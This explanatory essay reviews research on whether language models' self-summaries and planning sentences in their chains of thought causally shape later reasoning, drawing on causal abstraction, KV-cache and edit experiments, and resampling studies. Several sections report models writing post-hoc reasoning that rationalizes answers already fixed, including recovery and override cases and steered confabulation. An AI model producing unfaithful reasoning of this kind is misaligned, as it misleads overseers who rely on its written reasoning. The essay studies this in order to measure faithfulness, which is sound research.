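# How language models' summaries of their own reasoning affect the reasoning that follows

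## Two levels of reasoning, and how a summary could affect what follows

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer it. Researchers call this writing a chain of thought. Most of it is about the problem, but some is about the reasoning itself, such as what the model plans to do next, how far it has got, or whether a result looks right. Researchers have tested whether these remarks change the reasoning that follows or merely accompany it, using tasks that range from written arithmetic to long programming jobs.

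Take an invented example. A user asks a model how many pencils there are in 38 boxes of 24 and 17 boxes of 36, and the model writes:

> (1) 38 × 24 = 760 + 152 = 912.
> (2) That settles the first lot at 912, which I have checked. Only the second lot and the total are left.
> (3) 17 × 36 = 510 + 102 = 612.
> (4) 912 + 612 = 1,524.

Lines 1, 3 and 4 are object-level reasoning, meaning reasoning about the task itself. Line 2 is meta-level reasoning, meaning reasoning about the plan, progress, reliability or results of the object-level work. It is also a self-summary, a shorter statement by the model of what its own reasoning has done, found or decided. This summary is partly wrong, because line 1 contains no check. The model never returns to line 1, perhaps because it had stated in line 2 that the matter was settled, but it might have gone straight on to the second product anyway. The trace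 alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Monitoring and control

The two levels come from the psychology of memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) borrowed the terms "meta-level" and "object-level" from mathematics and philosophy to describe how people manage their own learning. In their scheme, the meta-level contains a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the upward flow of information, which informs the meta-level about the object-level. Control is the downward flow, by which the meta-level makes the object-level start, continue or stop something. They compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Monitoring and control form a loop, but they are logically independent, and either can occur without the other.

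A student preparing for a test judges how well she knows each item, which is monitoring, and decides when to stop studying it, which is control. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it. On the later test they recalled 49%. Their judgments were badly off but still seem to have determined when they stopped studying. Nelson and Narens conclude more generally that a system can use its own introspections as input even when they are distorted. They also describe the reverse case, a "spylike" mechanism that has information about the system but no control over it. So the accuracy of a self-summary and its influence on later reasoning need to be tested separately.

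Researchers who study language models often call all of this metacognition, but Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of the word in their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*. Many papers apply it to any model that reviews and revises its output. Others use it for the ability to judge competence from internal representations or to change strategy when the task changes. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, stay much closer to the psychology. They turn Nelson and Narens's loop into an algorithm and argue that systems which generate an answer and then verify it lack a monitoring stage before generation begins, though they offer no experiments. The terms "object-level" and "meta-level" assume less than "metacognition" does, because they describe only what a stretch of reasoning is about and don't imply that it controls anything.

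### What later text can draw on

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt x and output tokens z₁ to z_T, the probability of the whole output is a product of these steps:

P(z₁, …, z_T | x) = P(z₁ | x) × P(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × P(z_T | x, z₁, …, z_T₋₁)

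The chain of thought and the answer are two parts of this one sequence, and *CausalFlip* (2026) represents them this way. Even in models trained to reason at length before answering, the reasoning is ordinary text. Ronacher's *What Is Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a scratchpad that the model has learned to fill before its final answer. Line 2 of the pencil trace is therefore part of the input for line 3, just as the user's question is. A model's continuation from a given point is the text it generates from there onwards.

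A continuation can use more than the visible words. As the model processes each token, every layer computes an activation, a list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at that layer and position in the text. From the activation, the model computes two more lists, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to determine which earlier positions are relevant, then takes in the values from those positions. Saying that later text "reads" earlier text is shorthand for this lookup. Since a stored value reflects everything up to its own position, it can hold a conclusion that doesn't appear in the text.

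*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) tests models on a rule that they may cancel an order only if its status is pending. Changing the status from "pending" to "shipped" should change the decision from cancelling to refusing. Li computed the cache for one status, then replaced only the status's keys and values with those for the other. On Llama-3.1-8B, this barely moved the decision, recovering −0.028 of the change, where 1 would be the full change. Recomputing everything after the status recovered all of it. The model had already drawn the conclusion while processing the later text, and had stored it largely at punctuation marks and line breaks. In two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, copying the eight most influential of these positions from one run to the other recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, while copying eight random positions recovered at most 0.035. The gap was narrower in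 models from two other families, Gemma-2 and Mistral, where the influential positions recovered 0.95 and the random ones 0.48. When Li planted the opposite conclusion in the cache, the decision followed it even though the status in the prompt contradicted it.

When the model wrote a chain of thought before deciding, however, it went back to read the status, and replacing the status alone was enough to raise recovery on Qwen3-8B from 0.00 to 1.00. What a later step reads evidently depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning.

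A position can be useful for computation even if the text there is meaningless. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the researchers gave models a run of dots between the question and the answer. In one experiment, on addition problems that required two facts, they copied the cached keys and values for the dots from one problem into another. The first problem's answer then rose from 88th to 18th among the candidate answers to the second. Twelve of the dot positions, those where one of the facts was most often decodable, accounted for 65 of those 70 places. A summary might likewise help a model by supplying positions at which to compute, whatever its words are.

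However, a model does not always use the results it stores. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, gave a model instructions such as swapping the contents of two boxes, then trained a separate reader on the model's cache. The trained reader recovered 75% to 100% of the box contents it was asked about, compared with at most 6% without training. The original model made little use of those contents and mainly used the record as an address that told it where to look. Finding a plan or a doubt in a model's activations therefore does not establish that it has any effect. To test that, researchers need an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part of the system, made to see what else changes.

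### History, summary, later reasoning, answer

To set out the possibilities, this section uses H for the history (the reasoning up to some point), S for the summary of it, R for the reasoning that comes later, and Y for the answer. In the pencil trace, H is line 1, S is line 2, R is line 3 and the sum in line 4, and Y is 1,524.

```
H ───► S ───► R ───► Y
│             ▲
└─────────────┘
```

H and S can also affect Y directly, though the drawing omits those arrows. Because the model generates text one token at a time, any part of the text can affect any later part. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore treat each step as a function of the prompt, all the earlier steps and chance. Experiments are needed to determine which of these possible effects occur in a given case.

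| Possibility | Arrows that carry the effect | What happens to R if someone rewrites S |
|---|---|---|
| R reads the summary | S → R | It changes |
| H is a common cause of both | H → S and H → R | It stays the same |
| The summary is the only path | H → S → R, with H deleted | It changes, and no copy of H remains to correct it |
| An unwritten signal regulates R | H → internal state → R | It stays the same, unless the internal state changes too |

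If R reads the summary, the pencil model moves on to the second product because line 2 marks the first as settled. This is an example of what Nelson and Narens call control, and here it happens through the written summary.

The main rival explanation is a common cause, in which an earlier state produces both the summary and the later reasoning, so they agree although neither affects the other. Line 1 may have left the model in a state that makes it likely both to write "only the second lot is left" and to compute the second product next. If so, the model would still compute the second product if the sentence were deleted.

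Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, found something similar in GPT-3.5, using a simpler diagram with only an instruction, a chain of thought and an answer. On long additions, replacing digits in the model's written working with random ones lowered accuracy from 0.782 to 0.764. Suggesting a wrong answer in the instruction lowered it to 0.228. The answers evidently depended on the instruction and hardly at all on the working. On multiplication, the same model did need its working, and random digits there lowered accuracy from 0.454 to zero.

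Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, repeated the tests on DeepSeek-R1, a newer model than GPT-3.5 that thinks at length and then writes out a set of steps before its answer. Scrambling the steps cut its accuracy on addition from 0.996 to 0.278, so here the steps mattered even for an easy sum. Scrambling the thinking and leaving the steps in place made almost no difference (0.994). The steps came after the thinking and presumably restated much of what it had found. If so, the answer depended on the restatement.

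More recent evidence for a common cause comes from models' activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models four kinds of two-choice question. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the final answer from a model's activations at the last token before the reasoning began. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 pairings of model and task. It did worst on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where written reasoning generally helped the models most. The team then steered the models, changing their behaviour by shifting their activations along the probe's direction. This often flipped the answer, and the written reasoning changed to fit the new one. When steered towards judging a sentence about sport plausible, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball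 player.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models trained to reason, when they decide whether to call a tool (an outside program such as a search engine). A probe predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning, again with scores above 0.9. Steering flipped up to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the task and the steering strength, while steering along an unrelated direction flipped none. In one example, a model was asked to play a children's song but had only a volume control. It normally declined, but when steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

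This is strong evidence that one internal state can drive both the text and the outcome, but weaker evidence that the outcome was fixed in advance, because both teams kept steering while the model wrote. Even if the text and the outcome share a cause, the model may still be influenced by reading the text. Cox and colleagues also replaced whole chains of thought. When they substituted dots, the answer flipped in at most 20% of trials in 18 of the 20 pairings. When they substituted a misleading chain of thought, every model flipped more than half of its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms, which was also the task where written reasoning helped least. A model can therefore have an answer ready and still change it when the text contradicts it.

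Deleting H, which happens routinely, removes the arrow from H to R in the diagram. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to a family of models that anyone can download, tells developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer, so the next turn starts from the answer without the working behind it. Coding agents go further with compaction, which replaces older history with something shorter, usually a summary, so that work can continue. Anything R then has in common with H must have come through S or through what is still available, such as the original request or the files on disk.

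Li's results suggest that deleting the text of H is not enough for a clean test if the system keeps the keys and values it computed for the summary S while H was present, because these can carry conclusions from H that S does not state. The model has to process S again without H.

The remaining possibility requires no summary. An internal state that tracks difficulty or doubt could make a model check its work for longer, or stop sooner, without the model writing anything about doubt. This would be monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's sense, with both occurring within the model's activations. If the model also writes "I'm not sure about this", the same state may have produced both that sentence and the change in checking, which would make it a case of common cause.

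### What to ask of each case

In the pencil trace, the summary describes the reasoning accurately when it gives "912" but not when it adds "which I have checked", at least as far as the text shows. To judge its accuracy fully, we would also have to consider what the model computed without writing it down.

To test whether changing the summary changes what follows, an experimenter could alter 912 to 921 in line 2, leave line 1 alone, and see whether the total comes out as 1,533. Since generation involves chance, one continuation is weak evidence. Researchers therefore usually resample, generating many continuations from the same point with the original line and many with the altered one, to estimate how likely each outcome is in each case. Wei and colleagues distinguish this from two other levels of causal question. One concerns the internal mechanism by which the representation of one step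 affects that of another. The other, which they study themselves, concerns a single trace. They remove one step at a time and measure how much less probable the exact wording of each later step becomes. The levels can give different results. For example, removing line 2 might make the exact wording of line 3 much less likely, while resampled continuations still reach 1,524 every time.

To find out whether a summary's content matters or only its presence, an experimenter has to compare the real summary with a replacement of similar length that has different content or none, such as a run of dots. If the replacement works equally well, the benefit came from the extra positions or from the pause in the calculation. Removing a summary and falsifying it are also different tests. If the model can still read H, removing S may have no effect, because S only repeated information already in H, but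 a false S may still do a lot of damage. The anachronism results of Cox and colleagues fit this pattern.

### Summaries written for users

The diagram does not cover the summaries many people see, which several companies show in place of the raw chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the thinking never receives it. On later turns, Claude receives an encrypted copy of its full reasoning instead. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with optional summaries for the reader and encrypted reasoning items for the model. In Google's *Gemini thinking*, every thought step carries an encrypted signature, but the readable summary may be empty.

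A digest of this kind has an arrow from H but none to R. Rewriting it would change what the user believes but not the model's next step. It is not a self-summary, however well it describes the reasoning, and evidence about its accuracy doesn't show whether a summary controls the reasoning that follows.

Between tool calls, some Claude models write a progress note for the user on what they have just found and what they will do next. The user sees a summary of the note, but when the developer's program sends the conversation back, Anthropic restores the full note to the model that wrote it. So of the two versions, only the full note can affect the work that follows.

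## Adding numbers in writing: when a higher-level description counts as a cause

Written addition is a good test of whether a model uses what it has written, because arithmetic determines what should follow when a number changes. If someone changes a partial sum from 541 to 641, every later total that depends on it should rise by 100. Addition also raises the philosophical question of whether a higher-level description can count as a cause. "The first two numbers make 6" is a higher-level description of a network's state, but the network's activations already determine its output, which may leave nothing for the higher level to cause.

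### Swapping an intermediate value

Causal abstraction is a relation between a simple and a detailed causal model in which matching interventions have matching effects. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues turned this relation into a method for studying networks. The researcher writes a simple causal model that might explain the network's behaviour, looks for the parts of the network that might hold the model's variables, and tests each match by intervening on both the variable and the network part and comparing the effects.

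Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that it starts with the first two:

```
S₁ = a + b
answer = S₁ + c
```

The researcher suspects that location L in the network holds S₁. She runs the network on (2, 3, 4), the base run, where the answer is 9, and on (5, 1, 7), the source run, where S₁ is 6 and the answer is 13. Then she repeats the base run but replaces the activations at L with those from the source run, which is called an interchange intervention. The matching change in the simple model is to set S₁ to 6 and leave c at 4, which gives 10. If the network also outputs 10, it passes the test. If it outputs 9, the swap didn't change the answer, and if it outputs 13, L probably carries the source run's whole answer.

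One swap is not enough, though. Suppose the network actually adds b and c first, and L holds that sum. The swap then brings in 1 + 7 = 8, the network adds the 2 from the base run, and the output is again 10. With (5, 1, 9) as the source run, the first hypothesis still predicts 10, but the second predicts 12. The researcher therefore has to try many pairs of runs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a score called interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. The score depends on which swaps the researcher tries, so a high score on one set of inputs may not hold on another.

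Unlike a probe, a swap tests whether the information at a location affects the output. Swaps can also reveal differences between networks. Geiger and colleagues used them to compare two networks that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". The better network scored 88%, and the swaps showed that it partly followed the logical structure used to generate the test. The other scored 46%, and the swaps revealed no such structure in it.

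Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general condition. In words, it is:

τ(result of the network under intervention i) = result of the simple model under intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates states of the network into the terms of the simple model, and ω does the same for interventions. In the addition example, τ turns the activations at L into a number, and ω turns "replace the activations at L" into "set S₁ to 6".

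### What is left for the higher level to cause

Even if a network passed every swap test, some philosophers would deny that S₁ causes the answer. The best-known argument for this view is Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, which is about the mind. A belief depends on a brain state, and that brain state is already enough to cause what happens next, such as the movement of an arm. If the belief is something distinct from the brain state, then either the movement has two sufficient causes every time, which Kim found implausible, or the belief has no effect. The same reasoning applies to a network, because the activations at each layer determine those at the next, all the way to the output, and "the partial sum is 6" seems to add nothing to that chain.

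Kim's solution was to identify the belief with the brain state, so that there is only one cause. S₁ is harder to reduce in this way, because the network may encode a partial sum of 6 differently when it comes from 5 + 1 than when it comes from 2 + 4. Taken strictly, the argument also casts doubt on the activations as causes, since electric charges in a chip determine them.

James Woodward's interventionism instead holds, roughly, that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. On this view the partial sum S₁ and the activations can both be causes, because we can ask of each what would have happened had it been different. Critics object that a clean intervention on X should hold Y's other causes fixed, and nobody can change S₁ while holding fixed the activations that encode it. Woodward replies that this rule is meant for separate causes and makes no sense when applied to whatever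 a variable consists in. Kim wanted a cause to produce its effect, which is more than making a difference to it. Much of the dispute is about which of these two notions of cause to use, and experiments on networks won't settle that. For predicting or controlling what a model does next, though, what matters is whether a variable makes a difference.

Stephen Yablo's idea of proportionality gives a way to choose between levels of description. Geiger and colleagues retell his example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a crimson target. Crimson was enough to make it peck, but calling crimson the cause suggests that the bird would have ignored scarlet, which is false. Red is therefore a better description of the cause. Similarly, if every activation pattern for a partial sum of 6 leads to 10 when c is 4, and every pattern for 7 leads to 11, then "the partial sum was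 6" describes what mattered, while the full list of activations includes much that did not. The right level still depends on how the system behaves, so if the bird pecked only at crimson, "red" would be too broad.

In Kim's argument, the cause that competes with a summary is the physical state the summary consists of, so no experimenter can remove that state and keep the summary. The common cause discussed earlier differs because it comes before the summary and could operate without it.

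### The paraphrase test

A written summary has levels as well. "The first lot comes to 912" is a particular string of tokens, but it also has a content that other strings could express. To ask whether the content is the cause, let τ send each wording to its content. Two paraphrases, w₁ and w₂, then become the same value in the simple model, which can make only one prediction for both. If the simple model is right, both must lead to the same later reasoning. A third wording, w₃, with a different meaning becomes a different value. If the later reasoning depends on that value, it should change, and in the way the simple model predicts. The comparison is between probabilities:

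P(R | S = w₁) ≈ P(R | S = w₂)  (same meaning)

P(R | S = w₁) ≠ P(R | S = w₃)  (different meaning)

R has to mean the content of the later reasoning, such as which total the model reaches, because a model may echo the phrasing it has just read. In the pencil trace, changing 912 to 921 should change the total to 1,533, as before, but writing "the first lot comes to nine hundred and twelve" instead should leave it at 1,524.

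| Paraphrase changes R? | Change of meaning changes R? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes, as predicted | The content is the cause |
| Yes | Yes | The wording matters, perhaps together with the content |
| Yes | No | Something like length or tone matters |
| No | No | The summary is idle, or the model has another source for the same information |

Real paraphrases are imperfect because they change the length of the text and often how confident it sounds, and a model may be worse at adding numbers in words than in digits. So it matters how the answer changes. If the model answers 1,533 after the number is changed to 921, it has evidently used the new number. If it answers 1,207, the edit may only have disrupted the calculation.

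An experimenter can also keep the words and change what they say as a whole. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, randomly shuffled the sentences in finished chains of thought and had models answer from the result. Accuracy hardly changed, so the answers cannot have depended mainly on the order of the steps. Since an argument needs its steps in order, "the model followed the argument" would be too specific a cause in Yablo's terms, and the answers depended on some less specific property of the sentences.

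### Editing the working in word problems

*Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems* (Tan, 2023) is an early application of causal abstraction to written reasoning. Researchers studying activations have to search for the location that holds a variable, but Tan points out that in text anyone can see each number's role. In one problem, a raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 loose ones. The model wrote that the clusters hold 120 fruit, which gives 187 in all. Tan changed 120 to 206, deleted everything after the sentence containing that number, and let the model continue. It answered 273, which is 206 + 67.

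The experiment covered three models and 27 school-level problems that all three had solved with correct reasoning. Tan made over 1,300 edits per model to numbers in either the question or the reasoning. An edit counted as successful if the final answer matched the simple model's prediction.

| Model | Successful edits to the question | Successful edits to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 94.8% | 60.3% |
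| Cohere Command | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| Google PaLM Bison | 81.1% | 80.3% |

If the written reasoning had no influence, the last column should be close to zero. Tan changed the meaning of the reasoning but didn't test paraphrases. Still, the answers usually moved to exactly the predicted value, which is hard to explain as a reaction to wording.

GPT-3.5 was the best of the three models at this kind of problem and followed edits to its reasoning least often. Sometimes it ignored the new number, and sometimes it wrote that there had been a mistake and put the old number back. The table counts both as failures, but to correct a number, the model has to take in the altered text and also have the right value from somewhere else. So 60.3% probably understates how often GPT-3.5 used the text. The choice of problems may also have lowered this figure, since GPT-3.5 could solve all of them and may often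 have been able to recompute the number.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that reasoning which produces an answer and reasoning written afterwards to justify it can yield exactly the same observations, so telling them apart requires interventions. They turn each piece of reasoning into a program, run the program on similar problems with different numbers, and keep the reasoning only if the answers are usually right. With Llama-3-8B on mathematics, 86% of the examples passed the usual check for a correct answer, while 52% passed this test. Those that passed this test were also slightly better examples for the model to imitate. But the program runs outside the model, so the test shows only that the reasoning is a sound method. The model could still have written it out after reaching its answer some other way.

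### "Schrödinger's CoT"

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, used a narrower task and looked inside the model as well. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, add two three-digit numbers step by step. The model can probably do such sums without writing anything down, so it was an open question whether it would rely on its working. Its natural traces varied a little, so the team generated 256 in one fixed format, which differed only in the numbers. For 222 + 345, the working splits 345 into 300, 40 and 5 and then continues:

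```
222 + 300 = 522
522 + 40 = 562
562 + 5 = 567
So the sum is 567.
In final, output only "567".
```

The fourth line is a small self-summary. The team tested five points in the trace: the results of the three additions and the two numbers in the closing lines. At each point, they changed one number that the model's next number should depend on. For example, they might change the 522 at the start of the second line to 622 and see whether the model continues with 662 or 562.

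On average, the model produced the number that followed from the edit 39.3% of the time. For the second addition the figure was only 21.1%. The closing line should have been the easiest, because after "So the sum is" the model only has to copy the total from the line above. When that total had been changed, the model copied it about half the time and otherwise gave the original sum. Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half of these cases the model had already determined the answer independently of the text. (A later section takes up answers that a model settles before it writes its reasoning.)

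Further tests in the paper's appendices change how the low figures should be interpreted. The partial sum 522 appears twice, as the result of the first line and again at the start of the second. Changing only the first copy altered the next result in 9.4% of runs, changing only the second altered it in 21.1%, and changing both altered it in 100%. The model therefore relied fully on the text when the two copies matched, but when they differed it mostly got the result from somewhere else, most likely the two numbers in the question.

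The answer shown to the user followed the same pattern. When the team changed the number only in the last line, the model always gave the original answer. When they changed it in both closing lines, the model gave the altered answer 99.2% of the time, even though the additions above still led to the correct one. In the previous section's notation, the path from the history to the summary (H → S) was unreliable in this trace, but the path from the summary to the answer (S → Y) was almost perfectly reliable when both closing lines agreed.

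#### How the model continued after an error

In a second experiment, the team introduced an error at one of 12 points in each trace and let the model write the rest freely, which gave 3,072 continuations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all of the continuations, and two people labelled 60 of them.

| What the model did | Example | People (60) | Claude (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: pointed out the error and fixed it | "112 + 100 = 812? Wait, 112 + 100 = 212" | 73.3% | 66.6% |
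| Follow-through: carried the error to a wrong answer | 352 + 70 = 822, then 827 as the sum | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery: added a step that made the error harmless | 252 + 175 became 252 + 500 − 325 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 598 + 3 = 601, followed by "So the sum is 901?" | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The two columns differ partly because the 60 continuations came from only five addition problems. Claude agreed with the people on 57 of the 60 continuations, but the team had adjusted Claude's instructions until it agreed with them.

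Kang and colleagues count correction and follow-through as signs of reasoning, and recovery and override as signs that the model was justifying an answer it already had. In the recovery example, the text gave 500 where it should have given 100, and the model then subtracted 325, exactly enough to get back to 175. It is hard to see how it could have chosen 325 without already having the right answer or the original 175 to work towards. Corrections are harder to interpret. The model may have checked the sum and found it wrong, or it may have noticed that the text no longer led to the answer the model was working towards.

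These results also undermine a common measure of whether models rely on their reasoning, which is to insert an error and count how often the final answer changes. The model discussed the error in two-thirds of the continuations, but by Claude's labels its final answer was wrong in only 11.7% of cases. On that measure, the model would seem to ignore its text almost 90% of the time.

#### Where in the network the edit takes effect

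Kang and colleagues suspected that the model reacts to the edit itself. To test this, they returned to the second addition and left the text unchanged. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the position of the edited number with those from a run containing the other number. Swaps in middle layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered result, while swaps in earlier or later layers mostly left the original.

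We would expect late swaps to fail, because the model has already used the number by then. It is more surprising that early swaps fail, since they can affect all the later layers. The team's explanation is that the early layers check whether the number fits the rest of the text, so a change made after the check goes undetected. Swapping every layer up to a given one produced much the same pattern, which suggests that the model stores the sign of a mismatch at the position of the edited number itself.

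The fourth experiment concerned attention patterns, which determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier position. If the model responds to a suspicious number by drawing on it less, then forcing it to keep its usual pattern should make it follow the edit. The team recorded patterns from 20 other, unedited addition problems and imposed them on the 256 edited traces. The model produced the altered result in 73.3% of runs, compared with 21.1% when its attention could change. To check whether imposing another problem's pattern had an effect of its own, the team also imposed patterns from edited versions of the 20 problems, which produced the altered result in 14.7% of runs.

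Altering a number the model has written can change the mechanism the experiment is meant to measure. In an undisturbed run, the model probably computes the second sum from the number it has written. Once someone alters that number, the model shifts its attention and computes the result another way. The experimenter then sees little effect and may wrongly infer that the text never mattered.

The model may also have an internal signal of doubt. The team treated one direction in the activations, which other researchers had linked to backtracking, as a measure of doubt. Subtracting it at layer 12 raised the rate at which the model followed the edit from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random directions had little effect. That would fit an unwritten signal that regulates later reasoning. However, the average difference between edited and unedited activations was almost unrelated to the doubt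 direction, and the team calls the result inconclusive.

#### How far the conclusion reaches

For the second addition, the evidence is good. The 100% result with both copies changed agrees with the frozen-attention result and requires no intervention inside the network. But the 73.3% comes from a trace with altered text and attention borrowed from another problem, so it doesn't measure an undisturbed run either. The method also broke down elsewhere. At the first addition, borrowed patterns from edited runs often made the model output stray numbers that resembled the original or the altered result but matched neither. At "So the sum is", the model followed the edit less often with either kind of borrowed pattern than with none. Kang and colleagues suggest that this line draws on many sources of the original answer, so the original answer remains favored when the network is damaged. The evidence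 that the edit changes the mechanism is therefore weakest for the line that most resembles a summary. A different prompt, which gave no instructions about method, provides some support, because the first closing number did show the middle-layer window there.

The meaning of "mechanism" also matters. The edit leaves the network's weights unchanged, but the simple model, in which each result is the sum of the two numbers written before it, no longer holds. A slightly richer model could cover both situations: if the copies of a number agree, the network uses them, and if they don't, it goes back to the question. The abstraction framework assumes that one can set a variable without disturbing how the others work. An edited copy breaks that assumption in the simple model but not in the richer one. Kang and colleagues suggest extending causal abstraction to include the effect of the measurement.

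It is also unclear how general the pattern is. With other prompts, and with a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, most steps followed the text almost always or almost never. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied the flow of information inside models during multi-step arithmetic and reached the more favourable conclusion that models faithfully compute their answers step by step as they write. The two findings are compatible if models normally compute this way and use other methods only when the text looks wrong.

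This exposes a gap in the paraphrase test for summaries. Unlike a paraphrase, a false summary both changes the meaning and contradicts the history above it. If the false summary has no effect on what the model writes next, the contradiction may be why. A fairer test would remove the history or change it to match the false summary.

### Whether a flexible mapping can fit anything

Everything so far has relied on a translation between the network and the simple model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without limits on the translation, any algorithm for the task can pass every interchange test on the network, as long as its steps can be laid out in the order of the layers. Passing the tests then doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The theorem covers any network that solves its task and meets some fairly mild conditions, chiefly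 that each layer preserves all the information in the input and that, for any required output, each layer has some state that produces it.

Roughly, if no information is lost, the activations at L identify the whole input. A complicated enough translation can then compute what the algorithm would do and produce activations that make the network give that answer. In the example with three numbers, it could make a + b appear to be represented at L even if the network adds b and c first. Hilary Putnam and John Searle similarly argued that if the mapping can be chosen freely, almost any physical object runs almost any program.

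The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which the model has to name the recipient in a sentence about one person giving something to another. They trained flexible non-linear translations between a simple algorithm for the task and language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Interchange intervention accuracy still reached 100%. Linear translations, which are limited to operations such as rotating the activation space, came close to a perfect score only after the model had been trained.

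One reply is to restrict the translations. Geiger and colleagues define a network as implementing an algorithm only relative to a permitted class of translations. They describe a network that was shown two pairs of objects and had learned to judge whether both pairs, or neither, contained matching objects. No group of neurons corresponded to the intermediate judgments about each pair, but a rotation, which is a linear translation, was enough to reveal them. As of 2025 they knew of no causal variable in a pretrained language model that required a non-linear translation. The restriction is still an assumption about how networks store information, and it does not remove the problem entirely. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even linear translations sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, which suggests that the translations had learned part of the task.

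The better practical reply is to require the translation to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Their theorem guarantees only that a perfect translation exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or use it on unfamiliar inputs. Geiger and colleagues likewise tie the value of these explanations to generalization and prediction. The new cases have to differ enough from the training data, however, because the flexible translations did work on unseen examples that resembled it.

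Edits to written numbers largely avoid the objection, because researchers can read "541" as 541 without training a translation, as Tan and Kang's team both did. They still have to choose which copy of a number to treat as the variable, and Kang's results depended heavily on that choice. Prose summaries leave more freedom, because someone has to decide which sentences mean the same thing. Experimenters have to make that decision before they see the sentences' effects, since otherwise they could group the sentences so that almost any summary passed the paraphrase test.

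## Planning and backtracking sentences within a chain of thought

A model working on a hard mathematics problem writes calculations along with remarks such as "let me try another way" or "wait, that looks too big". In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied which sentences in such a trace change the direction of the reasoning, and called the most influential ones thought anchors. These were typically sentences about the reasoning itself, either plans or backtracking, in which the model returns to an earlier step to reconsider it.

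### How the team labelled the traces

The team studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a medium-sized model that learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and picked ten problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each, they took one trace with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled every sentence by its function.

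| Label | What the sentence does | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates formulas | 32.7% |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a formula or a detail of the problem | 20.1% |
| Plan generation | States or chooses a plan | 15.5% |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, re-evaluates, backtracks | 14.0% |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarizes results | About 15%, together with self checking |
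| Self checking | Verifies earlier steps | (see above) |
| Problem setup | Restates the problem | 2.4% |
| Final answer emission | States the answer | 0.7% |

The main finding concerns plans and doubts more than summaries in the narrow sense, because summaries of results fall under result consolidation. The labels are also rough. For example, GPT-4o labelled "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted" as plan generation, although it is an explanation.

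### Resampling with and without a sentence

Earlier researchers often measured a step's importance by stopping the model after it and forcing an immediate answer. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, calculations came out as the most important sentences. But a forced answer gives no credit to an early sentence that sets up a calculation the model has yet to do. They therefore let the model carry on, in four steps:

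1. Keep the trace up to and including sentence Sᵢ, generate 100 continuations and record their answers, A.
2. Cut the trace just before Sᵢ and generate 100 continuations. The model now writes its own replacement, Tᵢ, and everything after it. Record these answers, A′.
3. Discard the continuations in which Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ. A small separate model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as different if the similarity of their lists is below 0.8, the median in the dataset.
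4. Measure how far the two sets of answers differ.

The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here ≉ means "differs in meaning from", and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(a) × ln(P(a)/Q(a)) over all answers a, and it is zero when P and Q are the same.

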